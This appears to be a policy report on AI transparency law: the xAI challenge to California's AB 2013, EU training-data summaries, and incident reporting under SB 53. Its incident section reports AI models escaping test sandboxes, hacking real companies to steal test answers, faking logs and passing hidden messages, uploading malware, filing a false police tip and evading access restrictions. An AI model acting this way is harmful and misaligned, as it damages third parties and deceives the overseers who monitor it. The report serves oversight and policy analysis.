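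### How closely a court should look

xAI's second claim is that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. The outcome may depend on which of three tests the court uses. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain them:

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show | Who favors it here |
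|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that tell a speaker what to say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary | The trial judge |
| *Zauderer* review, named after another case | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commerce | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome; most laws pass | California and its supporters |

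Courts once reviewed most factual disclosures by businesses under the *Zauderer* test, but they have become less predictable. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is a controversial topic. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law requiring social media companies to report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. Courts have also rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule requiring phone retailers to warn customers about radiation limits.

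xAI compares AB 2013 to the social media law. It argues that California wants to root out what it considers biased data and so influence what models say, and that the exemptions for security, aircraft and defense favor some purposes over others. It also argues that consumers care about how well a model works, which its model cards already tell them, and that only competitors have the expertise to use details about datasets.

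California replies that the law requires companies to disclose only facts about a product. The state says these facts help people compare systems and judge where a model's biases or limits might come from. It also says xAI hasn't identified any trade secret that the law would make the company publish.

A group led by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology supported the state. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) calls the summary "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label" and argues that AB 2013 requires companies to disclose only what kinds of data they used and where they got them, not the datasets themselves or source code. This information matters to artists who want to know whether a developer paid for its data and to businesses worried about legal liability. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief that also asks for relaxed review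 of laws requiring accurate information about products.

The comparison with a food label fits what the law requires better than what companies have published. A cereal box lists wheat, sugar and salt by name. The phrase "publicly available data" in a company's disclosure is closer to "surfactant blend", a vague description that fracking companies used on FracFocus.

Sokhansanj and Arnold think laws like AB 2013 are easier to defend when they require companies to disclose facts, such as where the data came from, than when they require companies to assess their own bias. AB 2013 mostly requires factual disclosures.

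### A win for California, with a warning

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of the order. The judge decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they give people information that helps them choose between models, such as whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He rejected the bias argument because the phrase about biased data that xAI had quoted came from a labor group supporting the bill, and nothing in the law itself is aimed at controlling models' output.

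Bernal was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertising, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use information about training data. But he thought further evidence might show that high-level summaries were of limited use, or that the law went further than necessary. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but had not shown it was likely to win.

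The judge was less sympathetic to xAI's claim that the law is too vague. The company complained that nobody could know whether a summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages". The law doesn't define "dataset", and it refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used to develop it, which could include much more. Bernal answered that the list of topics gave enough guidance for now and that xAI seemed to use the word "dataset" without trouble. He left the question of training versus development for later.

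Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. xAI was partly responsible for this problem, since the best way to show that disclosure would hurt it would be to describe its secrets. But courts can examine confidential evidence privately, as Wyoming's supreme court suggested for fracking chemicals.

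xAI appealed, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. In its opening brief in May, the company argued that the only interest California had offered was "consumer curiosity", which isn't enough to justify compelled speech, and that the judge had relied on speculation that the state might find a better one. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarizes the brief.

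The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ended. Popular AI found no decision as of November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force. The court is deciding only whether to temporarily suspend enforcement against xAI, so the constitutional questions will stay open unless the judges choose to address them.

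Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53 is better protected against a trade-secret claim because it lets companies redact trade secrets. Supporters of disclosure quoted in the Transformer article expect California to win.

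### Harmless or useful

Arguing that the law requires very little disclosure helps California against the trade-secret claim. But the less the summaries contain, the harder it is for the state to show that they help consumers, which it must do to answer the First Amendment claim. The judge gave the example of a doctor who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. The doctor couldn't find out from OpenAI's summary, and Anthropic's doesn't name its datasets either.

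If the attorney general accepts summaries like these, xAI will struggle to prove that it has lost anything. If he demands the names of datasets, the public will learn much more, but xAI will have a better argument that California is taking its property and that the law is more extensive than necessary. The state therefore has some incentive to leave the standard vague until the courts rule. Meanwhile, companies have a strong incentive to disclose as little as they can.

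More precise wording might reduce the problem. For instance, a law could require companies to name major public sources but let them keep the proportions secret. xAI would probably still object, because it claims the choice of sources is a secret too. That objection would be weaker for a collection that every large developer already uses than for one that xAI found on its own.

AB 2013 is stricter than most state fracking rules in that it doesn't let companies write "trade secret" in place of an answer. But companies have still withheld the names of their datasets by answering in general terms. Researchers could count the secrecy claims on FracFocus, but they can't tell how many datasets are covered when a company's summary lists only "publicly available data."

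## The European Union's template for training-data summaries

California's AB 2013 lists the topics that a training-data summary must cover but lets each company write it however it likes. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The developers must use a standard template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

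The duty to publish a summary took effect on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce it until August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the EU market when the duty began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. By December 2026 researchers had found 80 summaries, scattered across company websites and model repositories. The best-known AI companies had ticked the template's boxes but given few of the names it asks for.

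### What the template asks for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) came out on July 24, 2025, nine days before the duty began. The summaries should help people exercise their rights under EU law, especially copyright owners and people whose personal data ended up in a model. The main fields are these:

| Data | What the developer must disclose | What it may leave general or leave out |
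|---|---|---|
| All training data | Types of data, a size range for each, languages, latest collection date | Exact sizes and the share from each source |
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones | Names of the smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and of what type | Who licensed it and what it contains |
| Other private datasets | Names, if the public already knows them | Names, if the public doesn't |
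| Scraped websites | Names and behavior of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, top 10% of domain names | The other domains, and individual works |
| User data | Whether it trained on chats with its models or data from its other products, and which products | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of any general-purpose models on the market that produced it | Names of unreleased models |
| Other sources, such as scanned books | A description | Titles |

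The last part of the template covers illegal content and opt-outs. EU copyright law generally lets companies copy online material for data mining unless the owner has opted out, so owners need to know which crawlers to block.

The size ranges are very broad. For text, the choices are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. For images the boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion, and for audio and video they are 10,000 and 1 million hours. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the small open model SmolLM3 all fall in the top range for text.

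A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets would have to name any dataset that supplied more than 300 billion. At most 33 datasets of one type can exceed 3%.

A developer ranks the domains it scraped by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. If it scraped 5 million domains, it lists 500,000, and the template suggests posting them as a downloadable file. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

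MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule. The Commission's own wording added to the uncertainty, because the notice asks for a summary "in a summarised narrative form" while the template asks for a list of names like "example.com". In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission again described the requirement as a list of the top 10% of domains, so a purely narrative answer is unlikely to be enough.

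The rule also has a large gap because it covers only sites that the developer scraped or paid someone to scrape. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that uses it has to name Common Crawl but none of the sites in it.

### Trade secrets without a trade-secret box

Unlike a FracFocus form, the template doesn't let companies withhold details by writing "proprietary". The Commission decided in advance which details they could withhold, and it asks for less information about the sources where secrecy matters most. The Act's preamble supports this approach by calling for summaries that are "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed".

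Licensed data get the most protection. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about the use because they signed the contracts. That is true of the publisher that made the deal, but it doesn't help a researcher studying what a model learned from, or another publisher trying to value its own archive.

For website owners whose domains fall outside the top 10%, the Commission only recommends that developers tell them on request whether they scraped a particular site. Open Future, a European group that had proposed its own version of the template, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office had replaced precise figures on dataset size and composition with broad ranges.

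### The first five summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, set out to grade the summaries that companies had published. They searched for phrases such as "public summary of training content", used the web-search features of ChatGPT and Google's AI, and then looked by hand through model repositories, legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them.

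An index of open-source models led them to smaller developers. By January 12, 2026, more than five months after the duty began, they had five summaries:

- SmolLM3, from Hugging Face
- Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative
- Bielik, from the Polish project SpeakLeash
- Bria 3.2, from Bria AI
- Phi-4, from Microsoft

The last is doubtful because Microsoft had posted a "data summary card" that resembled the template without saying that it was the summary the law requires.

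They scored each summary in four steps:

1. They divided the template into 242 small questions, each testing one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count toward transparency. Accessibility and comprehension count toward usefulness, meaning whether someone could act on the information.
2. One researcher gave each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and another checked the scores.
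3. They weighted the questions by importance, so that failing to name a dataset costs more than omitting a minor detail.
4. They left out questions that didn't apply, turned the totals into percentages and gave a letter grade for each of the two measures.

Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about its training data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

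These grades don't show whether a company obeyed the law. Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteered more, so a summary could meet every requirement and still lose points. A company can also score well when the template requires little information from it. For example, Bria, which said it trained only on licensed data, got 95% for usefulness. As Maynard points out, nobody outside the companies confirms that the answers are true.

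### One summary in detail

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 is a good example of a large company's answers:

| Field | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Size | More than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from platforms such as GitHub |
| Licensed data | Yes, text and images |
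| Other private datasets | "diverse domains and content types" |
| Crawler | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Most relevant domain names | Kinds of site, and endings such as ".com, .org, and .net" |
| User data | Yes, including chats from users who allow it |
| Synthetic data | Yes, from language, vision and speech models that it mostly doesn't identify |
| Other sources | "acquired physical texts" |

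The template asks for domain names such as "example.com", but Anthropic gave only the top-level domain, ".com". A newspaper or an illustrator can't tell from that answer whether Anthropic scraped their site.

AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 56% for transparency (a C) and 49% for usefulness (a D+). Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab, which is based at Trinity College Dublin and has continued their grading. The summary scored 90% for transparency on data processing but only 36% on public datasets, and it scored 24% for usefulness on scraped data. The lab said Anthropic adequately described its crawler but not what the crawler collected.

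The lab's calculation differs from the paper's method, which averages the six qualities within each section and then averages the sections. That method would give Claude Opus 5 about 72% and 61%. The published scores seem to pool all the weighted questions, so sections with many important questions count for more. The January scores show the same pattern, so comparisons between summaries should still hold, but the exact grades depend heavily on which method is used.

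Even so, Anthropic disclosed more on this form than in its summary for California, where it wrote only "billions of tokens" and left out its scanning of printed books. On the European form, it had to choose a size range and say whether it had used any other sources. The phrase "acquired physical texts" is vague, but authors can learn from it that Anthropic trained on books or other printed material.

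### From five summaries to eighty

The large developers gave little explanation for their delay. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't respond. A Swiss research initiative and a Polish volunteer project had already filled in the same form. Their task was probably easier, because a developer that trains mainly on public datasets has fewer sources to describe and fewer contracts and lawsuits to worry about. But OpenAI and Google could have left most of their contracts out of the form.

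In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized the companies for offering brief descriptions of their data instead of using the template. The leading developers still hadn't published a summary by March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

Maynard suggests that many companies were waiting for the 2027 deadline for older models, but that can't explain every missing summary. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists no summary for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, after the duty to publish one began.

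The approach of enforcement seems to have had more effect than the duty itself. On August 7, 2026, five days after the AI Office gained its powers, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the lab had found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. The typical grade was C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. Many of the faults were easy to spot:

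- No provider had named the specific websites it crawled.
- Most named Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could check which pages were in it.
- Mistral didn't name its crawlers, so website owners couldn't block them by name.
- Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which doesn't say whether it did.
- None mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

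By December 2, 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries. The lab had graded 64 of them and was still working on the other 16:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | 6 | 7 |
| B or B+ | 9 | 4 |
| C or C+ | 46 | 26 |
| D or D+ | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

The median grade was C+ for transparency and C for usefulness, slightly better than in August. Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France were among the highest-graded developers. No summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI scored above C+ on either measure. In August the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published theirs.

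The lab also thought that 46 models lacked a required summary, up from about 20 in August. Companies had released more models, and the lab had said it would start to treat some closely related models as needing separate summaries, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that companies were complying less. OpenAI, for example, published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary can cover several models if its contents would be identical for each, but outsiders usually can't tell whether they would be. Google made 14 of the 46 models, and it sometimes uses one document for a whole family of models.

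Four of the other models on the missing list belong to IBM, the top scorer in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM may not have filled in the template, or it may have put its summaries somewhere the lab didn't look. Either way, a company can publish a great deal about its data, and the lab can still find no summary in the one format that allows a direct comparison.

### What the AI Office has done

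The AI Office can order a company to correct its summary and fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data. An obviously inadequate answer is therefore easier to challenge than a specific but false one.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission didn't name, and dealt mostly with safety and copyright. Nemko Digital, a certification company, says the copyright questions covered the training-data summaries.

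These requests come before any formal investigation, but failing to answer one, or giving an incomplete or misleading answer, can itself lead to a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so a photographer who suspects that a summary is wrong can report it. By early December, there was no public sign that the office had fined anyone or ordered a correction over a summary. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in late November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which "Reporting AI incidents" covers.

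The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law agreed in May 2026, kept the duty to publish summaries. Companies had asked for more time, but lawmakers refused to delay the Article 53 duties, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. The package did postpone the Act's rules for some high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). It also extended some of the relief for small companies to slightly larger ones, according to Mondaq (2026), but it isn't clear whether those companies may now use the template's shorter list of domains.

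### A common form without a registry

The template has made companies' answers easier to compare. For example, OpenAI and Meta say they trained on user data, while the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 say they didn't. The standard questions also expose evasions. Readers might not notice that Anthropic's answer never mentions domain names if the question weren't printed next to it. The lab could grade 64 summaries with one set of questions only because their developers had filled out the same form.

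The Commission tells developers to post the form on their own websites and wherever they distribute the model, rather than file it in a central registry. Maynard found a PDF on one site, a text file in a model repository on another, and an interactive page whose answers had to be extracted from its code. The lab discovered some summaries almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. FracFocus was hard to search, but readers knew which website to visit.

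Without a registry, nobody can search all the summaries at once for a particular dataset or website, or get an official count of the missing ones. The lab's list is the closest substitute, and it depends on a few researchers continuing to look. In its *Recommendations*, the lab asks the AI Office to set up a central portal with an online form and all the completed summaries. The Commission has said it aims to offer the template as an online form, but its notice includes no commitment to collect the completed summaries in one place.

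A portal would make missing summaries obvious and old versions easier to keep. If it had fixed fields, it could also automatically reject some bad answers, such as a list of domain names that contains only ".com". But someone would need to see the developer's own records to check whether a plausible list was complete.

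## Reporting AI incidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. Since January, California has required developers to report serious AI incidents, but a state official said the OpenAI case didn't meet the law's threshold, and the other cases seem not to have met it either. The public learned of the incidents mainly because the companies chose to publish them.

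### What the laws count as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
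- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A model's deception doesn't count as a reportable incident if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. Theft of a model's weights doesn't have to be reported unless someone is hurt. The act's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that also covers thefts that cause property damage. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

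Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law define the term identically. The European Union's AI Act uses a different list.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| What counts | The four kinds above | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
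| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| What the public sees | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report from the office | No individual reports |

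OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. It gives them two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code counts cyberattacks as breaches, while California's list has no separate category for them. The AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed its main rules for those systems.

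### How a report works in California

A report under SB 53 can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The 15-day reporting period starts on the day the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts for a company that doesn't look for incidents.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority doesn't have to be the Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't require the developer to tell the people or organizations its model harmed.

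Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the state can fine only the large ones for not reporting. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can let companies follow an equivalent federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require them to send any reports to California.

The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymous, combined information. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) predicts that the office will publish this yearly report.

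### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, the model-sharing website Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the attack on its own, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

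Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so SB 53 could apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena work through that category in July:

- **Deception against the developer.** This was arguable. The agents cheated on OpenAI's test, but outsiders didn't yet know whether they had tried to hide it.
- **A test not designed to elicit the behavior.** This condition was probably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and apparently didn't plan for an attack on a real company.
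- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest to show, since a theft of test answers is a long way from mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

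Fake logs are good evidence of deception, so the case for a mandatory report became stronger after the official spoke. It still isn't certain that the law requires one, because the third condition must also be met. Arnold and Llerena think the law puts the steps in the wrong order, since a company has to judge what an incident shows about catastrophic risk before it must report the facts that would help others judge.

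OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed case in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

The attack changed OpenAI's position on the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had opposed SB 53 before asking the state to make it stricter.

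### The intrusions Anthropic found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found after reviewing 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In each, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside testing partner's setup was connected.

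Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

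The earliest of these runs was in April. Anthropic found all three incidents by July 24, notified the victims on July 27 and published its report on July 30. The two victims it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts it had missed of tests with internet access, including a fourth intrusion from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

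Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it had said they were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude believed it was in a simulation. In its September 9 report, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, ignoring signs that the targets were real. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that it was online, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

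That second report came 47 days after Anthropic found the first three incidents. If SB 53 had applied, the state would have received a report within 15 days, and it would probably have contained the July explanation. The law allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't require it to.

None of the four intrusions seems to have met the law's definition. They caused no known injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, and Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions. Mission Local says SB 53 didn't cover the Meta case either. Google's intrusions became public in September 2026, when *The Indian Express* published "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI".

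Developers weren't always the ones to report. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published a report on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time.

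The European Commission can also question companies about incidents, whether or not they had to report them. In November, it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A smaller case shows how much the reporting laws leave out. On July 18, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Claude filled in the form for an unsolved killing but left the name and contact fields blank. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

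The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the department complained about the wait.

SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small models, so it may be below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even if it isn't, the tip hurt nobody, and any deception was aimed at the police, not Anthropic. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

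The result would be the same under the RAISE Act because it uses the same definition, and the act wasn't yet in force. The EU's law presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a threshold ten times lower, so it is more likely to cover the model. But a tip that went into a spam folder isn't serious harm to health, property, the environment or infrastructure, and it would be hard to call it a breach of fundamental rights.

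If the tip had qualified under SB 53, Anthropic would have had 15 days from finding it to tell an office in California, which wouldn't have had to tell anyone in Philadelphia. The public couldn't have requested the report. At most, a yearly summary would have included the case in a total, without naming the company or the police department.

The case became public because Anthropic described it in a voluntary report on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the unwanted behavior into four categories:

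- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the impact was minimal, and it briefed the White House and notified each agency. It didn't name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

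The Philadelphia police publicly identified themselves as the victim. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) includes details from a police sergeant, who said Anthropic planned to publish its report that Friday. So the public learned where the incident happened because Anthropic had told the police, which SB 53 wouldn't have required.

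### Counting incidents from the news

Without public reports, people who study AI incidents rely mostly on journalism. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, takes submissions from the public, and its editors group news stories about the same event under one number. Since 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a monitor that uses software to find and group news stories.

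Both have to decide which stories describe the same event. Fortune ran an Associated Press story about the Philadelphia tip, and Prokerala ran one from an Indian news agency. A database that counted articles would list the tip many times. Stories about the Hugging Face attack are harder to match. The first ones described an unknown attacker and the later ones described OpenAI's test, so software could easily take them for two events.

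Even a careful editor has to choose what to count in a chart of AI incidents. Anthropic's July report could count as one announcement, three incidents or six test runs, or as the fifteen systems that ran the malicious package in just one of those incidents.

Definitions of an incident also differ. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD separates incidents that caused harm from "hazards" that plausibly could have. The Philadelphia tip might count as a near miss under the first definition and as a hazard, or not at all, under the second. Its date is also uncertain, since it happened in July but no journalist could have written about it before October.

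Media attention distorts the record further. An AI that gives the police a false tip about a murder makes national news. The cases in the same report that involved unnamed websites and link shorteners are much less interesting to the media, although they may reveal as much about how the model behaves.

Companies that look hard for problems will also appear more dangerous than companies that don't, and a developer that checked nothing would have a clean record. Anthropic, for example, searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found, and each case it disclosed can become an entry against it.

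News databases also can't provide an incident rate, because they don't record how often people used the models without trouble. Anthropic's first review found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The British institute saw unsanctioned actions in nine of 43, or about one in five. The two figures aren't comparable, because they come from different tests and count different things, but both include the total they were measured against. Researchers studying fracking could check on companies using records of spills and salt in streams, but the main evidence of most AI incidents is in the developer's own logs.

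### Who should see the reports

California's legislature kept the reports secret because they might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". For example, a public report on the Hugging Face attack could have helped other attackers if it had been filed before anyone fixed the flaw. Anthropic gave a similar reason for leaving out the names of organizations in October.

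Companies might also report more candidly if their reports are confidential. Arnold and Llerena note that under a voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. They suggest letting companies make some reports anonymous or combine them, so that no company suffers for looking for problems. The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence from AI to test it, because no confidential reports under SB 53 are publicly known.

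The events of 2026 are better evidence for making incident reports public. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had published a report. If OpenAI had reported only to a state office, Anthropic might have kept running tests with an open internet connection, and the victims of those tests might still not know what had happened. Anthropic then discovered the fourth incident while preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer.

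Outsiders also check whether companies obey the law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If California's first yearly summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing happened, nothing met the reporting criteria or companies failed to report.

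The security argument is a better reason to delay disclosure than to keep an incident secret permanently. Once a company has fixed a flaw and warned the victims, describing the incident does much less harm. Anthropic released the transcript of the PyPI attack within six weeks of first disclosing the attack. Arnold and Llerena propose letting a company send a simple notice first and the details later when a quick report would interfere with the response. They also want governments to be able to warn the public and other companies at risk.

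People agree less on how many incidents companies should have to report. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks and leaving companies room to experiment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Requiring companies to send a few sentences about a break-in would hardly restrict experiments, though finding the break-in can be expensive, as Anthropic's search suggests.

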